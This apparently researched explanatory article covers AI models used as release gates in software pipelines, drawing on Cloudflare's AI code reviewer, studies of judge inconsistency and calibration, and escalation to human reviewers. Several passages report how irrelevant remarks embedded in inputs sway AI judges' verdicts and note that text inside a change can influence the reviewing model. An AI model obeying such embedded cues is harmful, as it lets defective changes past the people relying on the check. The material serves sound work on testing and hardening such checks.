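# AI verdicts as deployment gates: pass, fail and escalate outcomes, and what to do when the check cannot answer

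## What a deployment gate does and why an AI verdict is different

A deployment gate is a step that a software change must pass before it can move further through the release pipeline, the mostly automated series of steps that takes new code from a programmer's machine to users. Gates have traditionally been tests, measurements and human approvals. Software teams now also use automated AI checks, in which an AI model judges a change or a new version and returns a verdict of pass, fail or escalate. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Escalating means holding the release and asking a named person or group to decide.

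An AI check can assess things that no test covers, such as whether a change behaves as described. But its verdicts are less reliable than test results. Some runs produce no usable verdict, so the pipeline also needs a rule for that case.

### One change from commit to full release

In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Amazon's cloud business reprinted a detailed article by its engineer Clare Liguori that follows a change through the company's own pipelines, from source to build, test and production (AWS, 2021).

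A programmer records a change in the version-control system (a commit) and asks to merge it into the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which releases come. At AWS, another team member must review and approve the change before the merge, and the pipeline blocks any commit that lacks this approval. Many teams elsewhere build and test the change before the review so that the reviewer can see the results, but at AWS the merge starts the pipeline. The build step compiles the code and runs unit tests, small programs that call one piece of the code with a fixed input and compare the result with an expected value. The pipeline then installs the new version in a series of test environments, where integration tests use the whole service as a customer would.

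The next stage is the canary, a trial of the new version on a small share of real traffic while the rest of the service, the control, keeps running the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives 5% of the traffic, customers see errors on 1% of requests instead of 20%. At AWS the trial typically takes at most 10% of the requests in a region, and the pipeline restores the old version automatically if an alarm goes off. A waiting period follows each stage, at least an hour after the trial and at least twelve hours after the first group of regions, so a change usually takes four or five business days to reach every region. Waze, the navigation company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

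A gate can sit before the merge, after the build, before production, or between the canary and the wider rollout. A bad change that gets past a gate before the merge can still be caught by the tests or the canary, but one that gets past the last gate reaches every user. Liguori also notes that in a fully automated pipeline, code review is the last time an engineer manually approves a change. If an AI check replaces the reviewer in such a pipeline, no one has to look at a change before customers use it unless the check escalates.

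### How an AI verdict differs from a test result

A unit test should give the same result every time it runs on the same code, but some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail though nobody has changed the code. Research cited in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the share of flaky failures in large projects at 2 to 16%. Engineers treat a flaky test as a defect and try to get rid of it, whereas variation is part of a language model's normal operation.

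This variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives two causes. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can alter a sum slightly, and servers process requests in batches whose make-up keeps changing. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word influences everything the model writes afterwards.

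An AI judge's verdict can vary a lot between runs on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran AI judges three times on the same items. On MTBench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Agreement was better on summarisation tasks, and none of the tasks involved code review, so the figure does not carry over directly to a release gate. It does show that a single run can hide inconsistency. If a check fails a defective change in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, a developer who can run it three times has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass.

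Even if an AI judge gave the same verdict every time, it could be repeating a mistake. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge repeats its own score separately from how well the score agrees with human ratings. Fixed-rule gates can have the same problem. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) audited such gates on the actions of running AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A rule about cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, while a rule about baggage allowances was wrong 40 of the 42 times it fired. Both rules were perfectly reproducible. But an engineer can trace a fixed rule's error and repair it once, which is harder with a judgement that shifts between runs.

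An AI check can also be wrong while giving no sign of doubt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave AI judges pairs of programs, one that had passed its tests and one that had not, and asked which was better. The judge had to pick one and could not answer that it was unable to tell. On the easy code-generation items, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, was right about 91% of the time. On the hard ones, it was right 40% of the time when the correct program came first and 52% when it came second, while random guessing would score 50%. Poor scores on the hard items are no surprise, because the benchmark's makers had sorted items by how many strong AI judges got them right, but nothing in the verdicts distinguished the hard items from the easy ones.

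Irrelevant remarks also changed the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues described the first program in the prompt as a refined revision, without changing the code. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy on code generation rose from 67.5% to 76.7% when that program was the correct one, and fell from 75.4% to 65.5% when it was not. A distracting remark also lowered a commercial GPT model's accuracy at judging unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

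The researchers in that experiment knew which program was correct, but a release team often has no authoritative answer to compare the output with. Testers call this the oracle problem. A unit test avoids it because a programmer wrote down the expected value. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, makes the reference answer an optional part of its formal definition because many judges work without one. Even experienced reviewers may disagree on questions like "is this readable?" or "is this safe to ship?" A team therefore learns how good its AI check is mostly afterwards, from incidents and second reviews. This evidence is lopsided because a bad change that got through tends to cause trouble that people notice, while a good change that the gate stopped never runs in production.

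### Judging a change and judging an AI system

A code change is a single item. The check reads the altered lines, perhaps with some surrounding code, to determine whether they contain a defect that matters.

A new version of an AI system needs different treatment because its behaviour depends on its prompt, the tools it can use, the underlying model and the code that connects them. Nobody can predict from a revised prompt how the system will treat the next thousand customers, so teams run the new version on many test cases and count how often its output is acceptable. In Bhardwaj's notation, an ordinary test checks that f(x) = y, meaning that the output for input x equals a known value, while a test of an AI agent checks that the probability of an acceptable output is at least some threshold θ. The new version counts as a regression if p_new < p_base − δ, meaning that its success rate is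 more than a tolerated margin δ below the old version's.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to systems that handle support tickets. The experimenters planted faults in the prompt. A fault in the policy instructions cut policy compliance by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other, and the gate failed both versions. It also failed a version with a subtler fault that lowered compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. A drop of 97 points is too large to need a statistical test, but telling whether a drop of 2 points reflects a worse system or an unlucky run depends on how many cases the team tried. When the runs so far cannot separate an acceptable version from an unacceptable one, the result is inconclusive.

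The two kinds of gate also differ in what should trigger them. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier updated the underlying model without notice. The team committed no changes in between, so a gate that runs only on commits would not have run.

An AI model may do the scoring here too, and then each test case's score has all the weaknesses of an AI verdict. Using several hundred cases partly cancels out random errors but not a fixed preference, such as one for longer answers, which can make a wordier version look like a better one.

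### Pass, fail, escalate and no answer

A pass moves the change to the next step. A fail stops it, and the author has to alter or withdraw it. An escalation also stops the change, but a named reviewer then looks at it and may release it unchanged. Three-way gates for AI systems already exist. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one that chooses between promote, hold and rollback. A hold becomes an escalation only when a specific person is responsible for resolving it.

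An unsure verdict is different from no verdict. A verdict is unsure when the check has examined the change and the evidence is too evenly balanced to support a pass or a fail. There is no verdict when the check returns nothing valid because of an outage, a timeout, malformed output or a run that never started. Google's canary system, which uses statistics rather than a language model, has a separate value for this second case. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the system evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day and returns PASS, FAIL, or NONE if unavailable infrastructure kept it from reaching a verdict. The designers deliberately left out a confidence score so that downstream tools would not each need their own logic for acting on one.

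An AI judge can fail to give a verdict even when every server is working. Zhao and colleagues asked their judges to reply in a set format. A Qwen model specialised in code did so on about 99% of inputs, but a general-purpose Qwen configuration did so on only about 44%. The general-purpose configuration often kept producing free text until it hit its length limit. A gate that relied on it would have no verdict for more than half of its changes.

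Doubt and outages call for different rules. Doubt concerns one change, and a person who studies that change may be able to resolve it. An outage affects every change in the queue and provides no information about any of them. Retrying in ten minutes may fix an outage, whereas sending the whole queue to human reviewers would overwhelm them. Retrying is a poor response to doubt, because a team that reruns the check until it gets a firm verdict is ignoring the warning. The distinction is less clear in some cases. For example, if very large changes exceed the model's length limit, the missing verdicts cluster on the changes that most need review. A log that records the reason for each missing verdict will show this pattern.

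Even Google's system treats FAIL and NONE alike in one calculation. It estimates what is normal for a service from the share of past results that were PASS, so either result lowers the share. If the share is too low, the system predicts failures and then ignores the ones it predicted. Under the published formula, a long spell of outages could make the system more lenient.

A gate can be designed to block the release or let it proceed when the check returns no answer. The first design is called fail-closed or fail-safe, and the second is called fail-open. These terms don't cover an unsure verdict, which leads to escalation under either design.

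### Safe for whom

In general engineering, a fail-safe device is one whose breakdown does the least harm. For a door, the safe position depends on what the door is for. If the power is cut, a fire door on an escape route is safe unlocked, because people have to get out, but a bank vault is safe locked. "Fail-safe" can mislead because it sounds like a recommendation. "Fail-closed" is plainer because it describes the position without implying that it is safe.

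Blocking a release leaves the current version running. If that version works, waiting does little harm. If attackers are exploiting a hole in it and the blocked change is the repair, waiting leaves the hole open. AWS pipelines block new deployments while a serious alarm is active, but developers can override the block when the change will end the emergency. An override is a human action that releases a change despite the gate, and it should leave a record. AWS can also shorten the waiting periods for an urgent security fix if very experienced engineers examine the change, but the fix still goes through all the usual steps.

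Delaying deployments also increases risk over time. Liguori warns that if a pipeline allows deployments only in short time windows, changes pile up, and the next deployment is more likely to include a harmful one. A gate that stays closed during a long outage would create the same backlog.

### The four errors

According to Google's guidance on canaries, criteria that are too strict stop good releases, and criteria that are too loose let bad ones through. Overly strict criteria can also lead to bad releases, because a gate that often stops good changes encourages people to override it. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users disregarded a canary failure and pushed out a broken release, and they trace many of these to mistrust of complex automation.

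Escalation adds two more possible errors. The check may escalate a case unnecessarily, or return a verdict on a case that a person should have decided, which is a mistake even if the verdict is right. How much of each error a team should accept depends on how much that error harms the team.

- False pass, a defective change that the gate lets through: the check approves a billing update that charges some customers twice.
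- False block, a sound change that the gate stops: the check takes the deliberate removal of unused code for the loss of a feature.
- Needless escalation, a case the check could have decided correctly: a senior engineer has to approve a corrected spelling on a help page.
- Missed escalation, a case the check should have handed to a person: the check passes a change to how long the company keeps customer data, without asking the legal team.

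## How an AI check turns a code change into a verdict

An AI check could simply ask a language model whether a change is safe to release. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, started with something nearly as simple. They gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement system, which runs when a programmer asks to merge a change (a merge request) and can approve or block it.

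### From changed lines to findings

The system first removes files that people rarely write by hand, such as copies of outside libraries, generated code, and lock files, which record the exact version of each library. It keeps database migrations, even those generated by a tool, because they change the structure of stored data. The AI agents cannot find defects in the removed files, so a team that copies the design needs another check for library updates.

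A short piece of ordinary code then assigns the merge request to a risk tier. A change of at most 10 lines in at most 20 files is "trivial", and one of at most 100 lines in at most 20 files is "lite". Anything larger gets a full review, as does a change of any size to a file whose path suggests security, such as a folder of login code. Two AI agents review a trivial change, four review a lite one, and at least seven take part in a full review. Size is only a rough guide to risk, since a risky one-line change, such as one to a price calculation, would count as trivial.

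In a full review, specialist agents examine the change for problems with security, performance, code quality, documentation, the release process and compliance with the company's engineering standards. Each agent is a language model that has its own instructions and can open other files in the codebase. The instructions list what to report and what to ignore. For example, the security agent should report a password written into the code but ignore risks that require unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare found the list of what to ignore more valuable, because without it the agents produced too many speculative warnings. Text inside a change can influence the model that reads it, so any AI check must treat that text as untrusted input.

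The specialists grade each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding is one that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. A warning is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an improvement worth considering. A coordinator then collects the findings, merges duplicates and drops any that look speculative, petty or wrong. It checks uncertain findings against the source code. In larger reviews, the coordinator runs on a more capable model than the specialists.

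### From findings to a verdict

The coordinator chooses the outcome from a fixed table, and GitLab, the platform that hosts the company's code, carries it out.

| Findings that remain | Outcome | Action in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approve |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | Approve |
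| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraw the bot's earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | Request changes, which blocks the merge |

The first three rows are passes and the last is a fail. Withdrawing approval resembles an escalation, since the change may need someone else's approval, but the table does not list that approver. Cloudflare says in an account of its work after two outages in late 2025 that changes flagged for diverging from its standards require additional manual reviews.

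The middle outcome depends on the severity of the findings, not on the model's confidence. The coordinator has already checked or dropped doubtful findings, so the table has no row for a check that is still inconclusive.

### Why graded findings are easier to audit

If a defective change gets through and causes an incident, a model that answered only "approve" leaves the team with little idea why the verdict was wrong. With graded findings, the team can see whether a specialist missed the defect or graded it too low. If the system also logs the findings that the coordinator drops, the team can check whether the defect was among them. The team can then improve the specialist's instructions if the specialist missed the defect, or change the table if it let a correctly graded warning through.

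Stored findings also let a team try a new rule on old cases. Before making every warning block a merge, the team can count how many of last month's merge requests the new rule would have stopped. A team with only a history of approvals would have to rerun the model on all of those requests, and the answers might differ from the first time.

Findings are also easier to dispute when they refer to a written rule. In *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia report that the reviewer cites the identifier of any company standard that a change breaks. The programmer can then look up the standard and argue about whether it applies.

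Applying Cloudflare's table still takes judgement. Ordinary code could count the critical findings, but a language model decides whether several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, so two runs with identical findings could end in different rows of the table.

A simpler rule avoids this. GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch* describes a gate on findings from a rule-based scanner, which grades them Error, Warning or Note. An administrator sets a threshold, such as "Warning and above", and any open finding at or above it blocks the merge. Developers can dismiss a finding if they give a reason. The same findings always produce the same outcome, but the rule is cruder than Cloudflare's because one mistaken warning can block a sound change.

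A table cannot correct a wrong grade. If an AI specialist calls a defect critical in one run and a warning in the next, Cloudflare's table can block the change the first time and approve it the second. Verdicts can still vary between runs, but the team can now see which step caused the variation.

### The bias toward approval

Cloudflare says its table is biased toward approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean merge request does not block it. The company defines a warning as a concrete risk or a measurable regression, so the system by design approves some changes it has marked as risky.

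Suppose 1,000 merge requests each have one warning, and 300 of those warnings point to real defects. A table that blocks them all would stop 300 defective changes and produce 700 false blocks. A table that approves them all would produce no false blocks and up to 300 false passes, or fewer if some programmers read the comment and fix the defect before merging. The second table is reasonable if later steps are likely to catch the defects with little effort. Cloudflare does not regard its system as a replacement for human review, and a canary can catch some of what people miss. A gate with no later checks would need a stricter table.

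The agents are told to ignore unlikely risks, and the coordinator drops speculative findings. Both rules will cause the system to miss some real problems. The system reports about 1.2 findings per run, which the company says is deliberately low.

### When a model does not answer

A check that calls seven models at once will regularly run into overloaded servers and outages. Cloudflare gives each specialist five minutes, or ten for the code-quality agent, which reads more files. The system ends any session that produces no output for 60 seconds, and after 25 minutes it aborts all specialists still running. It retries some failures, including answers cut off at the model's length limit, but it does not start a retry with less than two minutes left.

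When a model is overloaded, the system switches to the previous generation of the same model family, with no third model to try. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, falls back to Opus 4.6. After a two-minute pause, the system sends the failed model a single request to see whether it has recovered. The system switches only for errors that another model might avoid. It doesn't switch for invalid login credentials, which would fail with any model from the same supplier, or for a change that is too long, which would usually be too long for the older model as well. The older model may make different mistakes, so a team should record which model produced each verdict.

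Some verdicts were missing because developers cancelled the job, assuming it had hung. The more capable models can think for a long time without producing output. Showing developers a message every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking almost entirely solved the problem.

Cloudflare does not say what happens when every attempt fails. If a merge requires the bot's approval, a missing verdict blocks it. Otherwise, the change can go ahead without an AI review. Cloudflare does say that its manual override protects engineers from outages at model suppliers, which suggests that an outage can hold up a merge.

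It also doesn't explain how the coordinator treats a full review in which one specialist failed. The system marks the failed session as an error, but the table has no row for an incomplete review. If the coordinator ignored the error, a security agent that crashed would look the same as one that found nothing, and the change could pass without a security review.

A human reviewer can override the check by commenting "break glass" on the merge request, and the system then approves it regardless of what the agents found. The system looks for this comment before the review starts, so an urgent repair does not have to wait for the models, and it logs each override.

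### The first 30 days

Cloudflare reports that the system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026. That averages 2.7 runs per merge request, because the system reviews a change again when its author adds to it. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes 21 seconds. The mean cost per run was $1.19, ranging from $0.20 for trivial changes to $1.68 for full reviews, which made up about 60% of runs.

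The figures on findings are less consistent. The company gives a total of 159,103, but its breakdown by specialist adds up to 145,207. It also says that the security agent had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the breakdown puts the code-quality agent at 8.6%. The company does not report how many merge requests the system blocked. The 7,425 critical findings in the breakdown are not a substitute for that number, because one merge request can have several and the system repeats unfixed findings at each new review.

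Engineers used "break glass" on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%, the figure the company is proudest of. It shows that engineers seldom felt the need to force a change through, but it doesn't measure how often the verdicts were right.

The number of overrides is more useful as a share of blocked changes than of all merge requests, because nobody needs to override an approval. If the system had blocked 2% of merge requests, about 960, then 288 overrides would equal 30% of the blocks. Some of the overrides may have had nothing to do with a wrong verdict, for example if a supplier was down. The override rate also leaves out false passes, so a gate that approved everything would have a rate close to zero.

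Engineers also had easier ways to get past a finding. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved in the next review. According to GitLab's *Merge request reviews*, a user with permission to merge can also bypass another reviewer's request for changes, which leaves a warning on the merge request. Cloudflare does not say whether its engineers can use this bypass or whether the 288 would include it. Many people will also edit the line to satisfy a mistaken finding when doing so takes a minute.

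Other measures based on developers' reactions have similar weaknesses. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a study of an automated code scanner at Amazon, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the oracle problem makes the usual accuracy measures infeasible for industrial code. Companies often measure the fix rate instead, which is how often a finding leads to a code change. But this measure favours problems that are easy to fix. A developer can remove a password from the code in moments, whereas replacing a weak encryption method may take months if other systems depend on it.

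Complaints can also mislead. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check on a text-formatting function that engineers reported as wrong about once a week. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped once the team reworded the check's message. Experts would give a better estimate of accuracy by reviewing a random sample of both approved and blocked changes without seeing the AI verdict.

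Cloudflare lists several weaknesses of its reviewer. The agents see the change and the code around it, but often lack the reasons behind a system's design. They can detect a change to an API, the interface through which other programs use a service, but cannot confirm that all those programs have been updated to match. They are also weak at finding bugs that appear only when two processes run in a particular order. Large changes cost more to review, and the system warns when the coordinator's input takes up more than half of what the model can read at once.

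The first three weaknesses lead mainly to false passes, which do not show up in the override count. A stronger model might find more of the timing bugs, but it would not help with a design decision that nobody wrote down.

### Advising first and blocking later

An advisory check reports its findings but cannot stop a merge. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes one such service, in which AI agents comment on code changes on GitHub. It grades findings as Important, Nit or Pre-existing (bugs that were there before the change). Every run, including one that fails or times out, ends with the status "neutral", which never blocks a merge. The service also publishes the number of findings at each grade in a form that other programs can read, so a team can add its own rule, such as blocking any change with an Important finding. Because the service does not automatically retry failed or timed-out runs,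 a team that builds a gate on these counts has to decide what the gate should do when they are missing.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes different standards for checks that stop the build and checks that only comment during code review. Static analysis scans code for known patterns of error without running it. At Google, a check that stops the build must concern correctness rather than style, and it must produce no "effective false positives", meaning findings that lead to no positive action by the developer. A check that only comments can have up to 10%. An AI check that is often wrong would fail the standard for stopping the build but might meet the one for commenting.

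One drawback of advice is that people can ignore it. The Google team that maintained checks for C++ code found that developers ignored its warnings, so it turned them into errors that broke the build. It first fixed every existing instance of the problem across the codebase so that old code wouldn't break anyone's build.

Cloudflare uses a similar sequence for its written engineering standards, which contain SHOULD and MUST requirements, as Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. Once the person responsible for an area approves a standard, the AI reviewer can report violations, but only as advice. This gives teams time to adapt before a separate decision moves the standard to an "enforced" state. From then on, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge when a change breaks a MUST requirement, depending on severity, while SHOULD requirements remain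 advice.

Reimann reports that the reviewer flagged almost 230,000 violations in about four months. Almost 16,000 of them, or 7%, led it to withhold approval. In his introduction, he calls these 16,000 blocked merges, but one merge request can contain several violations, and withholding approval is milder than blocking a merge.

Cloudflare claims that earlier enforcement would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. In one of them, a Rust program called `.unwrap()`, a function that crashes the program if the operation before it failed. A company standard now bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. The claim is plausible but untested, since the reviewer would have had to notice the call and the engineers to fix it rather than override the verdict.

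A language model may also be the wrong tool for that rule. A linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules, can find a banned function in milliseconds and gives the same answer every time. Cloudflare is moving rules that a program can verify into linters and leaving rules that depend on context to the AI reviewer. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) concludes more broadly that not every rule should block a change.

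Other tools offer a trial period. GitLab's *MR Approval Policies Warn Mode (Beta)* describes a setting in which a security policy comments on merge requests without blocking them, so the security team can see the policy's effect before enforcing it. In an older version of its policy settings, the code scanner Semgrep started its default rules in a monitoring mode, and teams could switch them to commenting or blocking as they grew more confident in the rules.

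A trial period mostly provides evidence about false alarms, because developers see the findings and can object to them. It provides much less evidence about missed defects, which produce no findings. Before a team lets the check approve changes, it could test for missed defects by planting known ones in test changes and counting how many the check reports.

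## How to tell when the check is unsure

To escalate doubtful cases, a check needs a signal that identifies them, and a verdict alone does not provide one. In the formal definition by He and colleagues, an AI judge outputs a result, an optional explanation and optional feedback, but no measure of confidence. To get one, a team can ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities it assigned to the words in its output, or run the check again and see whether the verdict changes.

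### Calibration and ranking

A check is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, 90 of them should be right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of verdicts. A check that is 90% confident about 100 changes and right about 72 of them has a gap of 18 points.

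Confidence scores should be well calibrated, but they should also rank right verdicts above wrong ones. A check that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% for every change is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help identify which verdicts are wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

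### Asking the model how sure it is

The signal that takes the least extra compute is a confidence score that the model writes next to its verdict, which adds only a few words of output. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo for this score when it chose the better of two chatbot replies. The model agreed with human preferences 72% of the time, but it was overconfident, with a calibration error of 21.5 points. Its scores were barely better than chance at separating the verdicts that matched human preferences from those that didn't (AUROC 0.55).

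*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports a similar result for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On three sets of human preferences, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The model's token probabilities ranked its verdicts much better but had a higher calibration error on all three sets, so a team that looked only at calibration would have chosen the stated confidence. Newer models may do better, and a team can find out by logging their stated confidence for a few weeks and comparing it with the verdicts of human reviewers.

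A check can also let the model decline to answer. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a release gate for AI systems that help banks detect fraud and money laundering. Several AI judges score the new version's output, and each returns a short rationale and "a confidence or abstention field". If the judges disagree or their confidence is low, the item goes to a human reviewer. The published results cover the system's speed, so they do not show how well the field identifies doubtful cases. A gate with such a field should record an abstention as an unsure verdict, not a missing one.

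### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The probability of the token that states the verdict can serve as a confidence score. This score costs nothing extra if the model's supplier returns the probability.

In tests by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities were as overconfident as the confidence it stated, but they were better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.64 on chatbot replies and 0.73 on summaries. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.46 on the replies, which means its wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than its right ones.

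Irrelevant remarks can change these probabilities a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B a hard pair of programs, and it assigned a probability of 1.2% to the correct one. When they added a remark that the correct program's author communicated "in a confident, constructive tone", the probability rose to 70.7%. On an easy pair, the same remark about the wrong program lowered the correct program's probability from 97.7% to 59.4%. The researchers tried this on only two pairs, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

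Token probabilities are also less useful for some checks. If a model writes several paragraphs arguing for a verdict before stating it, it may give the verdict token a probability close to 1 even when the argument is weak. In a system like Cloudflare's, where the outcome depends on findings from several agents, no single token's probability measures confidence in the whole review.

### Running the check again

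Repetition works with any check, even one that returns only a verdict. Zhao and colleagues ran three judges twice on 5,352 pairs from a public benchmark. Each pair contained two programs (2,103 pairs), two repairs of a faulty program (2,409) or two unit tests (840), and the judges had to pick the correct one. The table shows how often the second run gave the same verdict as the first.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
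|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (version not named) | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts on unit tests were no more stable than coin tosses, which would match half the time. If a gate escalated every case in which the verdict changed, people would have to review 15% of the GPT judge's code-generation cases and 30% of its unit-test cases.

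Running every review twice doubles the cost. At Cloudflare's mean of $1.19 per run, running each of its 131,246 reviews a second time would have added about $156,000 in 30 days. Two runs also often fail to show that a check's verdict varies between runs. If a check would pass a change in 80% of runs, two independent runs agree 68% of the time, while five runs all agree only 33% of the time.

A judge can also repeat the same verdict and be wrong. Zhao and colleagues described the first program in each pair as confident in tone and the second as hesitant. On code generation, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its own verdict rose from 59% to 86%. The judge had become more consistent by using the descriptions as a shortcut. Its accuracy was 93% when the correct program was described as confident and 8% when the wrong one was.

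The GPT judge showed a milder form of this. The distracting remark that lowered its accuracy on unit tests also raised its consistency on them from 70% to 82%. Its accuracy with that remark was 61.0% according to the paper's results table, while the 62.5% in the introduction is for a remark naming a well-known model as the source. The researchers measured the GPT judge's accuracy only with the correct answer in first place, where they also attached the remarks.

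### Changing what should not matter

A verdict that depends on the code should stay the same when the order or format of the input changes. Without any added remarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct program 61% of the time when that program came first and 44% when it came second. Swapping the order would reveal this preference, while repeating the check in the same order would not.

Badshah and colleagues turn the swap into a confidence score. They ask the judge about both orders, average the probability it gives one of the answers, and calculate the entropy of that average, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 95% when A comes first but only 15% when it comes second. Each number alone looks decisive, but the average is 55%, and the entropy is 0.688 out of a maximum of 0.693. A judge that gave A 95% in both orders would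 score 0.199. The method takes two model calls and ranked verdicts better than checking whether the two orders agree.

A code review has no pair of answers to swap, but a team could reorder the changed files, reword the instructions, or run the check with and without the author's description of the change. A different verdict without the description doesn't necessarily mean the check is unsure, because the description often explains the purpose of the change, and a reviewer may rightly decide differently without knowing it.

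Another approach is to vary the examples in the prompt. Jung and colleagues gave the judge five sets of example judgements, each from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on chatbot replies fell from 21.7 to 9.5 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72. When the researchers assigned the example judgements at random, the calibration error still fell to 11.3 points and the AUROC still rose to 0.71, so most of the improvement seems to have come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people.

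These tests miss any bias that follows the content when the order changes. If a bad program keeps its reassuring description, the judge may choose that program in either order.

Zhao and colleagues propose escalating cases when the verdict is unstable. If two runs disagree, swapping the order changes the verdict, or an irrelevant cue noticeably shifts it, the pipeline should set the case aside instead of forcing a verdict. They recommend looking first for evidence that does not depend on presentation, for example by compiling the code, running tests or scanning it with fixed rules, and otherwise asking a person. They did not test this proposal, so they give no figure for how many wrong verdicts it would catch.

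### Asking a second model

A second model can catch mistakes that are specific to the first. It requires at least one more call, and someone has to maintain another prompt and watch another supplier's updates.

Comparing two models' verdicts helps more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model passes 20 of 100 defective changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass about 4 of the same defective changes. If they share 15 mistakes, both will pass those 15 changes, and the gate will report agreement on each one.

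The two Qwen judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments shared many weaknesses. The "refined revision" remark that misled Qwen3-4B also lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on code generation by 27 points when it described the wrong program. References to authority, visible reasoning and a confident tone also made both models more likely to choose the wrong program. Without any remarks, however, Qwen3-4B was more accurate when the correct program came second, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was more accurate when it came first. A team that compared the judges only by swapping the order of the programs could wrongly conclude that their errors were unrelated.

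Both models come from the same developer. The GPT results don't show whether a model from a different developer would help, because the researchers never attached a remark to the wrong answer when testing that judge. A team can measure the overlap by running both models on the same known defects and counting how many both miss.

### Deciding only the confident cases

If a check produces a confidence score, the team can let it decide only the cases that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the check decides, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

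The numbers below are invented. They describe a check that a team has run on 1,000 changes with known answers.

| Minimum confidence | Decided by the check | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Risk | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 56 | 7% | 200 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 60% | 24 | 4% | 400 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 40% | 8 | 2% | 600 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 2.5% | 800 |

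If the team can tolerate a 4% error rate, it might choose a threshold of 0.80 and review 400 changes by hand. A better confidence score would allow more coverage at the same risk. A score with an AUROC of 0.5 would leave the risk near 12% in every row, so the extra reviews would not make the automatic verdicts safer.

Risk rises slightly in the last row. With only five errors, this could be chance, or the check could be giving a few wrong verdicts with high confidence. The table also counts false passes and false blocks together, but they rarely do equal harm, so a real gate may need a separate threshold for each.

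### How *Trust or Escalate* sets the threshold

Choosing a row from such a table is risky because the error rates come from a sample. The measured 4% could be 6% on the next thousand changes. Jung and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead compare the target with an upper bound on the error rate, not the measured rate.

The user chooses α, the tolerated rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure then works as follows.

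1. Collect cases with human labels. The main experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on each case and record its verdict and confidence.
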